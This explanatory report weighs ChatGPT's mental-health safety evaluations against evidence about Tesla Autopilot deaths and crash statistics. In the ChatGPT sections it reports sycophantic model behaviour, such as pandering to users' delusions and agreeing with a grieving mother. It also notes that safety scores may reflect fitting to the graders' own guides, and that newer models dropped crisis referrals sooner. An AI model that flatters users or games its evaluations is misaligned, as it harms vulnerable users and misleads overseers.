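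Together, the two estimates show how hard it is to identify the people in most danger. Even if all of the estimated 1,500 people who died were among the 1.2 million who showed explicit signs of suicidal intent, only about one in 800 of that group would have died that week. A perfect detector of suicidal language would therefore still predict deaths very poorly.

### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI reported its largest gains from the October 2025 update. In the tests described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a second language model judged whether replies broke the company's rules. On conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% with the August version to 92.6% with the October one. On emotional reliance, it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. The gains on self-harm were smaller because the August version already did fairly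 well. The share rose from 87.4% to 93.3% when users expressed intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% when they asked for instructions.

The large gains probably overstate the model's improvement, because OpenAI used the same detailed guides to good replies both to train the model and to track its progress. A model can learn to satisfy such a guide without becoming equally good at helping people in situations OpenAI did not foresee. The tests also concentrate on difficult cases, so a 7% failure rate does not mean that 7% of ordinary conversations about these subjects go wrong.

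The clinicians' ratings are better evidence because people made the judgements, although OpenAI recruited them. In 630 difficult cases involving self-harm or suicide, the clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. For severe mental-health symptoms, the reduction was 39%. These are substantial improvements, but roughly half of the undesirable answers about self-harm or suicide remained. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, so some would have accepted answers that others rated undesirable.

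OpenAI's later results are more mixed. The table gives the percentage of acceptable replies in two self-harm tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The standard test scores the last reply in a fixed conversation. In the simulation, another program plays a user who tries to provoke failures, and every reply counts.

| ChatGPT model | Standard test | Simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84.6% | 81.6% |
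| GPT-5.5 Instant | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 update | 87.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 update | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 93.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | 93.2% | 91.1% |

The June update brought a large improvement, but the August models lost about half of that gain in the simulations. The rate of unacceptable replies tripled from 3.3% with the June update to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that the increase was statistically significant but released the model anyway. It said trials with real users had not shown a rise in undesirable responses, and promised to investigate why the results differed.

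That explanation may be right, because the simulated users are deliberately difficult and the tests leave out the app's extra safeguards. But real users in this kind of danger are rare, and a trial could easily be too small to detect a change in how ChatGPT answers them. OpenAI also relied on reassuring user trials before it released the sycophantic update of April 2025.

A low failure rate per reply can also mean a high chance of failure over a long conversation. If each reply had an independent 9.9% chance of being unacceptable, a 20-reply conversation would have an 88% chance of containing at least one unacceptable reply (1 − 0.901²⁰). At the June model's rate, the chance would be 49%. The true figures are probably lower, since failures tend to cluster in the same conversations.

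In the tests for teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable replies about self-harm 98.7% of the time, but only 80.8% about eating disorders, up from 63.5% for the June model. OpenAI's voice models also improved on self-harm. The main one scored 96% in OpenAI's tests, up from 89% for its predecessor, but its score for emotional reliance fell from 88% to 82%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports further gains over GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did better on conversations that reveal the user's intent to commit self-harm or violence only when read as a whole, which is roughly where earlier models had the most trouble. It also did better in all six categories of the tests for teenagers.

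OpenAI keeps changing its tests, so comparing scores across the whole period would be misleading. GPT-5 scored 93.3% on self-harm intent in October 2025, and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 84.6% on a later self-harm test, but the newer model was not necessarily worse. Outsiders therefore cannot use OpenAI's published scores to work out how much safer ChatGPT has become since Musk's warning.

### What outside tests add

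Independent researchers broadly confirm that newer models are safer than GPT-4o. The clearest evidence comes from a test that OpenAI did not design, in which Moore, Mock and colleagues found that delusional replies fell sharply between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

The audit by Nepal and colleagues, however, found that newer OpenAI models did worse on one important behaviour. When users refused outside help, these models stopped recommending it sooner than older ones did. OpenAI's tests might not detect this, because a sympathetic reply that no longer mentions a crisis line may not break the company's rules. A model's scores could therefore improve each year while it became less persistent in recommending help.

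If ChatGPT keeps suggesting a hotline, a user who has already refused it five times may leave. The most useful test would measure whether people contact a friend or a clinician after the conversation, which neither OpenAI's scores nor these audits do.

### Whether protecting some users makes ChatGPT worse for others

Altman told Musk that OpenAI has to protect vulnerable people while letting everyone else benefit from ChatGPT. Some arithmetic shows why this is difficult. Suppose 1.2 million of 800 million users are at risk, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1.14 million people and wrongly flag about 8 million. These accuracy figures are assumptions, and rather generous ones for software that infers people's intentions from text.

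The detector would catch 1.14 million people at risk and miss 60,000. It would also flag 1% of the other 798.8 million, or about 8 million people. Of the roughly 9.1 million people it flagged, only one in eight would be at risk. The general formula is

share of flagged people at risk = c·p / (c·p + f·(1 − p))

where p is the proportion of users at risk (0.0015 here), c is the proportion of them the detector catches, and f is the proportion of other users it wrongly flags. The result is low because p is so small. OpenAI made the same point in October 2025, comparing the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

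Changing the detector's sensitivity moves the errors from one group to the other. The figures below are again only illustrations.

| Setting | People at risk missed | Other people flagged | Share of flagged people at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 12,000 | 39.9 million | 3% |
| Middle: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 60,000 | 8.0 million | 12% |
| Permissive: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 240,000 | 0.8 million | 55% |

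Moving from the middle setting to the cautious one would identify another 48,000 people at risk, but would also flag about 32 million more people who are not at risk, or about 670 false alarms for each additional person identified.

Whether false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Someone shown an unnecessary hotline number loses a few seconds. Passing their conversation to a more careful model is little more disruptive, and they may not notice. Cutting off the conversation or telling a relative is a serious intrusion if the software is wrong, and it could discourage people from talking honestly to the chatbot.

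It would therefore make sense for OpenAI to use a sensitive detector for mild measures and a much stricter one for drastic measures. Trusted Contact follows this logic by having a person review each case before any message goes out. OpenAI could not review every flag from the middle setting, because at five minutes per case, 9.1 million cases a week would require about 19,000 people working 40 hours each.

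Altman's argument is weaker where ChatGPT had clear signs that a user was at risk. Zane Shamblin's parents say he described his plan openly. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, so ChatGPT must have recognised the danger in at least some of his messages. The alleged failures mainly concern what ChatGPT wrote next. Responding more carefully to people who have openly said they want to die takes almost nothing away from users who are planning a holiday or writing code.

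Better models also ease the conflict. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refused fewer harmless ones. In its tests of safety summaries, users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without them. A company with a fixed detector has to choose between misses and false alarms, but OpenAI can spend money and time reducing both. The trade-off explains why some failures are unavoidable, but not why OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025.

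### Altman's changes of direction

OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's content restrictions in February 2025 and tightened them sharply after the Raines sued in August, according to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*. In September, OpenAI said in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflicted.

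On 14 October Altman announced that OpenAI would loosen ChatGPT's restrictions again. He wrote that the company had made it "pretty restrictive" out of caution over mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". Verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with it from December. Thirteen days later, OpenAI published its estimates of how many users were suicidal or psychotic.

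OpenAI did not make the change in December as planned. It was still preparing to allow adult content when it introduced age prediction on 20 January, as Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) noted. The new system therefore had two purposes, to protect teenagers and to make it easier for OpenAI to relax the rules for everyone else.

The principle behind these changes, to treat adults as adults and children with more caution, is reasonable. But an age check can't identify adults in crisis, and Altman's phrase about users without mental-health problems assumes that OpenAI can tell who they are. The worked example suggests that it would make many mistakes. Emotional or erotic conversations may also be riskier for lonely adults than for others.

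Altman accused Musk of similar inconsistency, but Musk's two complaints don't conflict. One was probably about "woke" answers, and the other was about pandering to delusions. Fixing the pandering would take little away from other users, who also benefit from a chatbot that corrects their mistakes. It might make ChatGPT less popular, since people in experiments preferred the sycophantic version, but that would hurt OpenAI more than its users.

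### The dispute with Laura Reiley

In an interview published in early October 2026, Vanity Fair's editor, Mark Guiducci, asked Altman whether he knew who Laura Reiley was. Altman said he did not. Guiducci began to explain that Reiley's daughter had died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had not told her to kill herself. An OpenAI publicist interrupted to say that two minutes were left and that she would like to move on to the future. IBTimes UK reported the interruption under the headline *OpenAI Publicist Tells Journalist to 'Move On'* (2026).

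Altman answered anyway, calling these "some of the hardest questions that we face" and saying that OpenAI tries to follow expert opinion, but that "experts also aren't sure what to do". TMZ's *Sam Altman Confronted About ChatGPT Helping 29-Year-Old Woman Edit Her Suicide Notes* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged both good and bad versions of people turning to AI when they are uncomfortable with a human therapist. Asked about giving researchers access to such conversations, he first said "probably not without their consent", then dropped the "probably".

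Reiley replied in an essay for the magazine on 9 October. Her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, had left hundreds of pages of conversations with a ChatGPT persona she called Harry. Reiley said she would gladly give them to researchers trying to learn what turns vague suicidal thoughts into a plan. According to TMZ's *Sam Altman Ripped By Suicide Victim's Mother* (2026), she found it "a little rich" for a technology company to defend privacy when the industry earns money from personal information. She also called Altman's remark about uncertain experts "either disingenuous or misinformed", because researchers had been asking for this kind of data.

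Altman was right that experts are uncertain. OpenAI's own clinicians disagreed about roughly a quarter of the replies they rated. But one reason for the uncertainty, as Reiley had pointed out, is that OpenAI holds the largest collection of these conversations, while outside researchers have to work with simulations or the logs of a few dozen volunteers.

Privacy is a serious objection to releasing people's conversations without their consent, even after they have died. Rottenberg had hidden much of her distress from her family and her therapist, and she might not have wanted strangers to read about it. The objection is weaker when a family already has the logs and offers them, as Reiley did. OpenAI could ask users in advance whether researchers may study their conversations after their death, much as people register as organ donors. It could also let approved researchers analyse the data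 on OpenAI's computers without copying it.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri expressed sympathy for the family and said the company continues to strengthen its safeguards with advice from clinicians. Those safeguards might have done little for Rottenberg. ChatGPT repeatedly urged her to seek professional help, and she already had a therapist. Age prediction and parental controls would not have applied to a 29-year-old, and Trusted Contact would have alerted someone only if she had chosen to use it.

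Reiley also gave ChatGPT the manuscript of her forthcoming book about her daughter and asked it to judge its own conduct. Giacomazzo reported that ChatGPT wrote that it had done wrong and that an apology was warranted, but said this was different from proof that it had caused the death. Reiley thought the answer explained the technology's main weakness better than any person had. But it is poor evidence of what happened to Rottenberg, because a chatbot that tends to agree with its users could be expected to agree with a grieving mother whose account it had just read.

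## How many people have died in crashes involving Autopilot?

When Altman wrote "more than 50", the best-known unofficial count was 65 deaths worldwide. Its compilers considered Autopilot's use confirmed in the crashes that caused 54 of them. Official American figures are lower, partly because they cover fewer years and only one country. A review by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects, covered at least 32 deaths up to August 2023. It found that drivers' misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a role in crashes that killed 14 people.

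### Where "more than 50" probably came from

The closest match to Altman's figure is in Wikipedia's *List of Tesla Autopilot crashes*, which gives 65 reported deaths as of October 2025 and describes 54 of them as verified by NHTSA investigations or expert testimony. A copy printed on 11 February 2026, three weeks after the exchange, has the same numbers, so they were almost certainly on the page when Altman wrote his post. Someone who had seen the 54 might well write "more than 50", but this doesn't prove that Altman used the page. He could equally have taken the number from an article or a chatbot that had repeated it. Wikipedia's editors have not updated either total since.

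Wikipedia's footnote for these totals leads to TeslaDeaths, a website and dataset described in TSLAQ's *Tesla Deaths* (2024). TSLAQ is a loose network of Tesla critics, many of whom have bet on a fall in the company's share price, so its members have a motive to look hard for deaths. They record any Tesla accident that killed a driver, passenger, cyclist, motorcyclist or pedestrian, whether or not any software was in use. Within that much larger list, they count the deaths in which someone has claimed that Autopilot was on and those in which its use has been confirmed. Wikipedia's 65 and 54 are probably these two counts.

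"Confirmed" here means that the system was on, not that it caused the crash. Wikipedia's wording, which refers to NHTSA investigations, suggests more official checking than probably took place. The largest investigation NHTSA has published covers only 29 fatal crashes, and the agency set aside more than half of them. Many of the other confirmations probably come from reports that Tesla has to file with NHTSA, which the agency publishes largely as it receives them.

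The Wikipedia list describes only 28 fatal crashes, in which 31 people died, so readers can't use it to check the figure of 54. In at least two of the 28 crashes, the Tesla's driver assistance was on but does not seem to have caused the death. In Corona, California, in March 2023, a pickup truck ran a red light and hit a Tesla, killing the Tesla's driver. In Riverside, California, in July 2022, a motorcyclist hit a dividing wall and fell, and the Tesla behind struck the motorcycle but not the rider.

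### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

NHTSA closed its main investigation of Autopilot on 25 April 2024. The investigation covered about two million Teslas and 956 crashes from before the end of August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes how investigators examined the crashes. For 446 crashes between early 2018 and August 2022, they used videos from the cars, data logs and event data recorders, which store what a car was doing just before an impact. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions and had videos and logs for only some. NHTSA says it reached similar conclusions from both groups, but the evidence for the second is weaker.

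Investigators then set aside 489 crashes, and the other 467 fell into three groups.

| What NHTSA found | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver turned off the automatic steering, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside: another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
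| Set aside: too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Set aside: crash unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| Set aside: an early version of Full Self-Driving was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside: other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The 29 fatal crashes in this review killed at least 32 people. The 15 in the detailed analysis killed 18. NHTSA did not publish the number of deaths in the other 14, but each killed at least one person. News reports often summarise the review as "over two dozen deaths", as NDTV did in its article on the exchange, but 29 is the number of crashes.

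The same summary also overstates Autopilot's role, because NHTSA set aside 16 of the 29 fatal crashes. Seven of those were unrelated to the investigation or happened when Autopilot was not fully engaged, and another vehicle was at fault in four others. The remaining 13 fatal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the document that closed the investigation, says that in at least 13 fatal crashes "foreseeable driver misuse of the system played an apparent role".

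All 13 were frontal collisions, and in most frontal collisions an attentive driver would have had time to react. Investigators had enough data on 109 frontal collisions to work out how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was visible for at least ten, and for less than two seconds in only eight. In a separate set of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

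One of the fatal crashes happened near Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Tesla travelling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. The driver was responsible for watching the road, but NHTSA also blamed Autopilot's design, because its warnings did too little to keep drivers attentive.

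In the crashes where drivers turned off the automatic steering, they usually did so by moving the wheel hard enough to override it, which left the cruise control on. The car then kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the impact came less than five seconds after the automatic steering switched off. A count of only the crashes in which Autopilot was fully on at impact would leave out all of these.

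### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes since 2021 under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which it last changed in June 2025. When a system like Autopilot was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash, the company must report the crash if someone died, someone went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

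The 30-second window includes crashes in which the driver or the car switched the system off at the last moment, and some in which the driver took over well before the impact and then made an unrelated mistake. Crashes reported under the order therefore deserve a closer look, but a report is not a finding that the software was at fault.

The order misses crashes that the carmaker doesn't know about. A Tesla can send crash data to the company only if it has a mobile signal and its antenna survives. The company receives data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. During its review, NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had not detected.

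Fatal crashes are less likely to escape notice, since most are violent enough to trigger airbags and attract the police. But in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, no airbags deployed when a Tesla on Autopilot slid under a trailer, killing the driver.

Tesla now accounts for about 85% of crash reports involving driver-assistance systems. By July 2026, Electrek had counted 3,763 separate Tesla crashes, including 207 in May, the highest monthly total so far. By October the count was approaching 4,000. These figures don't show that Tesla's system is the most dangerous. Electrek accepts that Tesla drivers probably use driver assistance for more miles than other carmakers' customers. Tesla's cars also report crashes automatically, while many competitors have to wait for a customer to complain.

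The order has produced several death counts but no official running total. *Tesla cars involved in 10 of the 11 new crash deaths* (Krisher, 2022) covers one early batch of data. By June 2023, the total for Tesla had reached 17, according to the OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Linked to Hundreds of Crashes and 17 Deaths* (2023). NHTSA publishes the reports in spreadsheets each month, but the accompanying text includes no death count.

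Those spreadsheets contain little information about how the deaths happened. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three details confidential: the crash description, the software version, and whether the car was on a road where the system was meant to work. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that researchers need the descriptions to understand why crashes occur. According to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Tesla has withheld the description in 99.9% of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none.

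Electrek has been matching Tesla's crash reports to local news stories by comparing the town, month, time and car model until only one crash fits. By 15 October 2026 it had identified nine fatal crashes that the press had covered without mentioning driver assistance. Tesla's reports describe the use of the system as verified in eight of the nine. After a motorcyclist died in Moraine, Ohio, reporters called the other vehicle "a sedan" and did not identify it as a Tesla.

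These nine deaths suggest that counts based on news reports are too low, since volunteers can't include a crash that nobody has linked to Autopilot, but they don't show that the system caused the deaths. In Clute, Texas, a Tesla was going 104 mph before it left the road. Autopilot doesn't normally drive that fast by itself, so the driver may have been pressing the accelerator, and police thought he might have had a medical emergency. The two deaths in Florida and Arizona in which a Tesla had stopped in a live traffic lane look more suspicious because they are so similar, but Tesla holds much of the evidence. Electrek is also openly critical of Tesla, and its page doesn't date the crashes, so some may have happened after Altman's post.

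### Why the totals differ

The table compares the main counts of deaths.

| Count | Place and period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the government, according to the OECD | US, to June 2023 | 17 |
| NHTSA's review, including crashes it set aside | US, January 2018 to August 2023 | At least 32 |
| NHTSA's review, excluding crashes it set aside | US, January 2018 to August 2023 | 14 |
| All reported deaths, according to Wikipedia | Worldwide, January 2016 to October 2025 | 65 |
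| Deaths with "verified" use, according to Wikipedia | Worldwide, January 2016 to October 2025 | 54 |

Part of the gap arises because NHTSA's review ended more than two years before Altman's post, and crashes continued after that. The last year it covered had 14 fatal crashes in which someone alleged that Autopilot was on. If that rate had continued until January 2026, there would have been about 34 more, bringing the broad total to around 66 deaths. The same year had four fatal frontal collisions, a rate that would bring NHTSA's narrower total to about 24. Both estimates are rough, and the steady rise in crash reports suggests they are more likely to be too low than too high.

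The two estimates show that the accuracy of Altman's "more than 50" depends on which deaths are counted. Counting every death in a crash where someone reported that the system was on easily gives a total above 50. But Altman's figure is more than double the estimated number of deaths in which NHTSA would probably have found that misuse of Autopilot played a part.

Geography matters less. The Wikipedia list describes deaths in China, Japan and Norway that American regulators don't count, but only one in each country. Deaths abroad that never reach an English-language list may well be a larger problem.

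The numbers are harder to compare because they don't all cover the same product. Altman mentioned only Autopilot, while Wikipedia's 65 includes at least two deaths with Full Self-Driving in use. NHTSA grouped crashes with the early version of Full Self-Driving separately. Tesla withholds the software version in its more recent reports, so the public usually can't tell which system was on. Electrek infers this from what the car was doing. For example, it attributes a crash during a turn at a junction in Batavia, Illinois, to Full Self-Driving because Autopilot isn't designed to make such turns. Anyone outside Tesla and NHTSA therefore probably can't produce a current count of deaths involving Autopilot alone.

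Counts also depend on whether a driver's claim that Autopilot was on is enough to include a crash. Drivers who have hurt someone have a reason to blame the software. A driver who hit a woman boarding a tram in Melbourne, Australia, in 2022 said that Autopilot was on, but when she pleaded guilty, she admitted that it had been off. The victim survived, so death counts don't include the crash, but a count based on drivers' claims could easily include a fatal crash with a similar false claim.

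### What a car's data can settle

In the first well-known American case, the car's data left no serious doubt that Autopilot was on. Joshua Brown died in Williston, Florida, in May 2016, when his Tesla hit a truck that was turning across the road. The car's log recorded that he had used Autopilot for about 37 minutes of the drive and that it had warned him 13 times to put his hands on the wheel.

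The log didn't establish who or what was to blame. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and recommends changes but can't order them, concluded that the truck driver had failed to give way. It also found that Brown was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation, and that Autopilot's design had allowed this. The death appears in every tally as one Autopilot death, although all three factors contributed to it.

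Autopilot's role was less clear in an earlier death in China. Gao Yaning died in Handan in January 2016, when his Tesla hit a stationary vehicle on a motorway. Tesla said it had "no way of knowing" whether Autopilot was on, because the damaged car could not send its data. But a memory card in the car had kept a record. Two years later, after Gao's family obtained its contents, Chinese media reported that Tesla had acknowledged Autopilot was on two minutes before the crash.

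This crash might be missing from an official count because of its date and place, and also because two minutes is outside the 30-second window in the American order. The system may well have stayed on until the impact, but that report alone doesn't prove it. The case shows why a death can remain unconfirmed for years, especially if the family has to sue to get the data.

Sometimes the data no longer exist. In May 2022, a Tesla ran off a mountain road in Evergreen, Colorado, hit a tree and caught fire, and the driver died. His passenger told the emergency operator that the car had been using its "auto-drive feature". The fire destroyed the car's records, and the car had not sent any to Tesla because the place was so remote. State police found no sign of braking, which they thought was consistent with the system being on. The driver's blood alcohol level was more than three times the legal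 limit. Investigators had only the passenger's account and the tyre marks, so they could not confirm that the software was driving.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, near Houston, and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was in the front room. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police the car's self-driving software was on. Musk and Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, denied that the software was to blame.

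In his denial on X, Elluswamy wrote that the driver "manually overrode self-driving" by pressing the accelerator all the way down, that the car reached 73 mph, and that the pedal was still down after the crash. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the post four days after Avila's death. Tesla had not yet given the public any way to check these claims.

NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report published on 15 July, states that the driver engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. It continued straight where the road ended at a junction, crossed a driveway and crashed into the house.

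The data therefore supported both the driver's statement that he had turned the software on and Elluswamy's statement that the driver had overridden it, and contradicted any suggestion that the software was not in use. Shepardson of Reuters wrote that the findings support Tesla's argument that the driver's actions caused the crash. That is the most natural reading, since software can't be responsible for the speed when the driver has overridden it by pressing the pedal all the way down. By then prosecutors had charged the driver with manslaughter, according to the local news site Covering Katy. A court may still hear evidence that is not yet public.

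The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, including why the driver pressed the accelerator so hard. He might have confused it with the brake, fallen ill, or expected the software to slow down or steer whatever he did. The last possibility would make the software's design relevant even though the software was not controlling the speed. NHTSA has opened its own investigation.

The override may not settle who was to blame. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot with his foot on the accelerator when his Tesla ran through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides. A jury still found Tesla partly responsible. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) compares the two crashes and leaves open whether automation or negligent driving causes such deaths. The comparison is limited because the Florida driver was using an older system and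 had dropped his phone.

Avila's death belongs in the federal data because the driver had used the system shortly before the crash. But on the evidence so far, it would not count as a death caused by a software error. People using the same reliable data could therefore disagree about whether to include it in the total.

Tesla released its account of this crash within four days, though it withholds the descriptions of nearly all the others. The NTSB's findings suggest the account was accurate. But if Tesla tends to publish details when they show its software was not at fault, the best-known cases will make the system look better than the full set would.

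### Whether Altman's number was fair

Altman's figure was fair as a count of deaths that people had linked to Autopilot. Wikipedia counted 54 verified cases and 65 reported ones, and extending NHTSA's broad count to January 2026 gives a similar result. His phrase "crashes related to Autopilot" was also suitably loose, since it did not blame the software for the deaths.

Altman's "apparently" was justified, but he gave no source, so readers could not learn that the figure probably came from Tesla's critics by way of Wikipedia. They also could not tell that it mixed two products and several countries, and included crashes in which another driver was at fault. NHTSA's finding about 14 deaths was older and covered fewer deaths, but Musk would have found it much harder to dismiss, because investigators had examined those crashes and concluded that Autopilot's design was part of the problem.

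## Was Autopilot safe enough to release?

Altman wrote that Autopilot was "far from a safe thing" for Tesla to have released. American regulators found that its design did too little to keep drivers watching the road, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to correct this. Even with this flaw, Autopilot could have prevented more crashes than it caused, but nobody has published the data needed to determine whether it made driving more dangerous overall.

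### Tesla's case for Autopilot

Musk has long argued that Autopilot saves lives by reducing human error. Drivers get tired, read messages and misjudge distances, and software that steers and brakes steadily could prevent some of the resulting crashes. If it prevents enough of them, delaying its release until it is perfect would lead to more deaths. A death count like Altman's "more than 50" can't refute this argument, because there is no record of any crashes Autopilot prevented.

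Tesla's main evidence is the average distance its cars travel between crashes, which it publishes each quarter. The latest Autopilot figures appear to be from the third quarter of 2025. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* puts them at one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 993,000 miles without it. The average for all American cars was one per 702,000 miles in 2023, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025). A Tesla using Autopilot therefore looks about six times safer than one without it and nine times safer than the average car.

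In February 2026 Tesla published similar figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Cars using it in the United States and Canada had 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one per 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. *Tesla Reveals Supervised FSD Has Driven Over 8.2 Billion Miles* (Shaikh, 2026) reported that Tesla advertises this as seven times fewer major collisions.

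However, Tesla's figures for Autopilot had been getting worse. InsideEVs' *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* reported that crashes had risen for a third straight quarter and that Tesla's claimed advantage had fallen from ten times to nine within the year. The trend is probably the most useful part of these reports, since it compares Autopilot with itself. But according to Electrek (2025), Tesla stopped publishing the data for more than a year and edited the older figures when it resumed, so even the trend is uncertain.

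### Why the raw comparison misleads

The biggest problem with the comparison is that people use Autopilot mainly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, while the figures for other driving cover every kind of road.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose Teslas crash once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every 600,000 miles elsewhere, whether or not Autopilot is on. Suppose also that motorways account for 95% of the miles with Autopilot and 30% of the miles without it. The average distance between crashes is

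miles per crash = 1 / (m/a + (1 − m)/b)

where m is the share of miles on motorways, a is the distance between crashes there, and b is the distance between crashes on other roads. This gives one crash per 3.1 million miles with Autopilot and one per 805,000 without it. Autopilot would look almost four times safer, although in this example it makes no difference at all.

The comparison with the average American car is also biased. Electrek points out that Tesla drivers tend to have newer cars and higher incomes, and that such drivers crash less whatever software they use. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas removes some of this bias but doesn't account for differences in road type.

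The two figures also measure different things. NHTSA noted that Tesla's published rates usually cover only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes. If the national figure covers all police-reported crashes, the average car would have an airbag crash about once every 3.9 million miles (702,000 divided by 0.18), and Autopilot's advantage would shrink from nine times to 1.6 times.

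That correction is too crude to rely on. It would also imply that Teslas without Autopilot are about four times worse than the average car, which is hard to believe, so the two counts must differ in other ways too. But the ninefold advantage may depend largely on how each side defines a crash, so it is poor evidence that Autopilot saves lives.

Drivers who take over also complicate the figures. When a driver sees a danger that Autopilot has missed and brakes in time, no crash occurs, and the miles count in Autopilot's favour. When the driver brakes too late, Autopilot may already be off at impact, so whether the crash is counted depends on how long before impact the system can have been switched off. NHTSA's 30-second window includes many such crashes, though the agency used 15 seconds in a later inquiry into Full Self-Driving. In either case, the figures measure the software and a supervising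 human together, so they can't show how safely the software drives by itself.

Tesla has begun to publish more detail about Full Self-Driving, including separate figures for major and minor collisions. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* reported 2.9 million miles between major collisions with Full Self-Driving, against 505,000 for all American drivers. The Verge Today put the Full Self-Driving figure at 5.1 million. The lower figure may leave out motorways, where Tesla claims a larger advantage, but the reports don't explain the difference. Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has published several studies of Autopilot, told The Verge Today that on the surface the system seems to perform "fairly well", but that he puts "very little faith in these numbers because of Tesla's past deceptions".

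Politicians have also questioned the figures. A letter published by Senator Markey's office says that Tesla's claim of 85% fewer crashes rests on a revised method, and that such broad statements imply the company has rigorous data behind them. Tesla could probably produce a much fairer comparison by setting miles driven with Autopilot against miles driven without it in the same models, on the same types of road and in similar weather. Outsiders can't do this from federal crash records, partly because the published versions are so heavily redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised the problem of redactions again in November.

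### What independent studies have found

The most favourable official finding about Autopilot came in January 2017, when NHTSA reported that the rate of crashes that deployed airbags fell by almost 40% in Teslas after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. The study's design was sensible because it compared the same cars before and after the installation and counted all their miles.

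But *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* repeated the analysis, using data obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, and concluded that the result was not well founded. It traced the problem to the mileage figures for the cars when Autosteer was installed. Comparing crash rates before and after installation requires accurate mileage for both periods, and an error in either can make the rate appear to fall when it did not.

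Insurers' researchers have since studied similar systems from other carmakers. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, examined Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. Some of these cars had partial automation, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, as Autopilot does. Others had only simpler aids, such as automatic emergency braking or a system that helps keep the car in its lane. The study compared crash rates by equipment, regardless of when drivers switched the automation on.

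The BMWs with partial automation did not crash significantly less often than those with lane-departure prevention alone. The Nissans with partial automation had fewer crashes on motorways, but they also had fewer on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom have used the system. The most likely explanation is that these cars or their owners differed in some other way.

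Researchers could not make this check in an earlier study of insurance claims because the claims did not record the type of road, according to Automotive Dive, so the 2024 study added police crash reports. The Nissan research shows how easily a false benefit can appear. HLDI, the insurers' data institute, had said in an older bulletin that early evidence indicated Nissan's system was preventing crashes.

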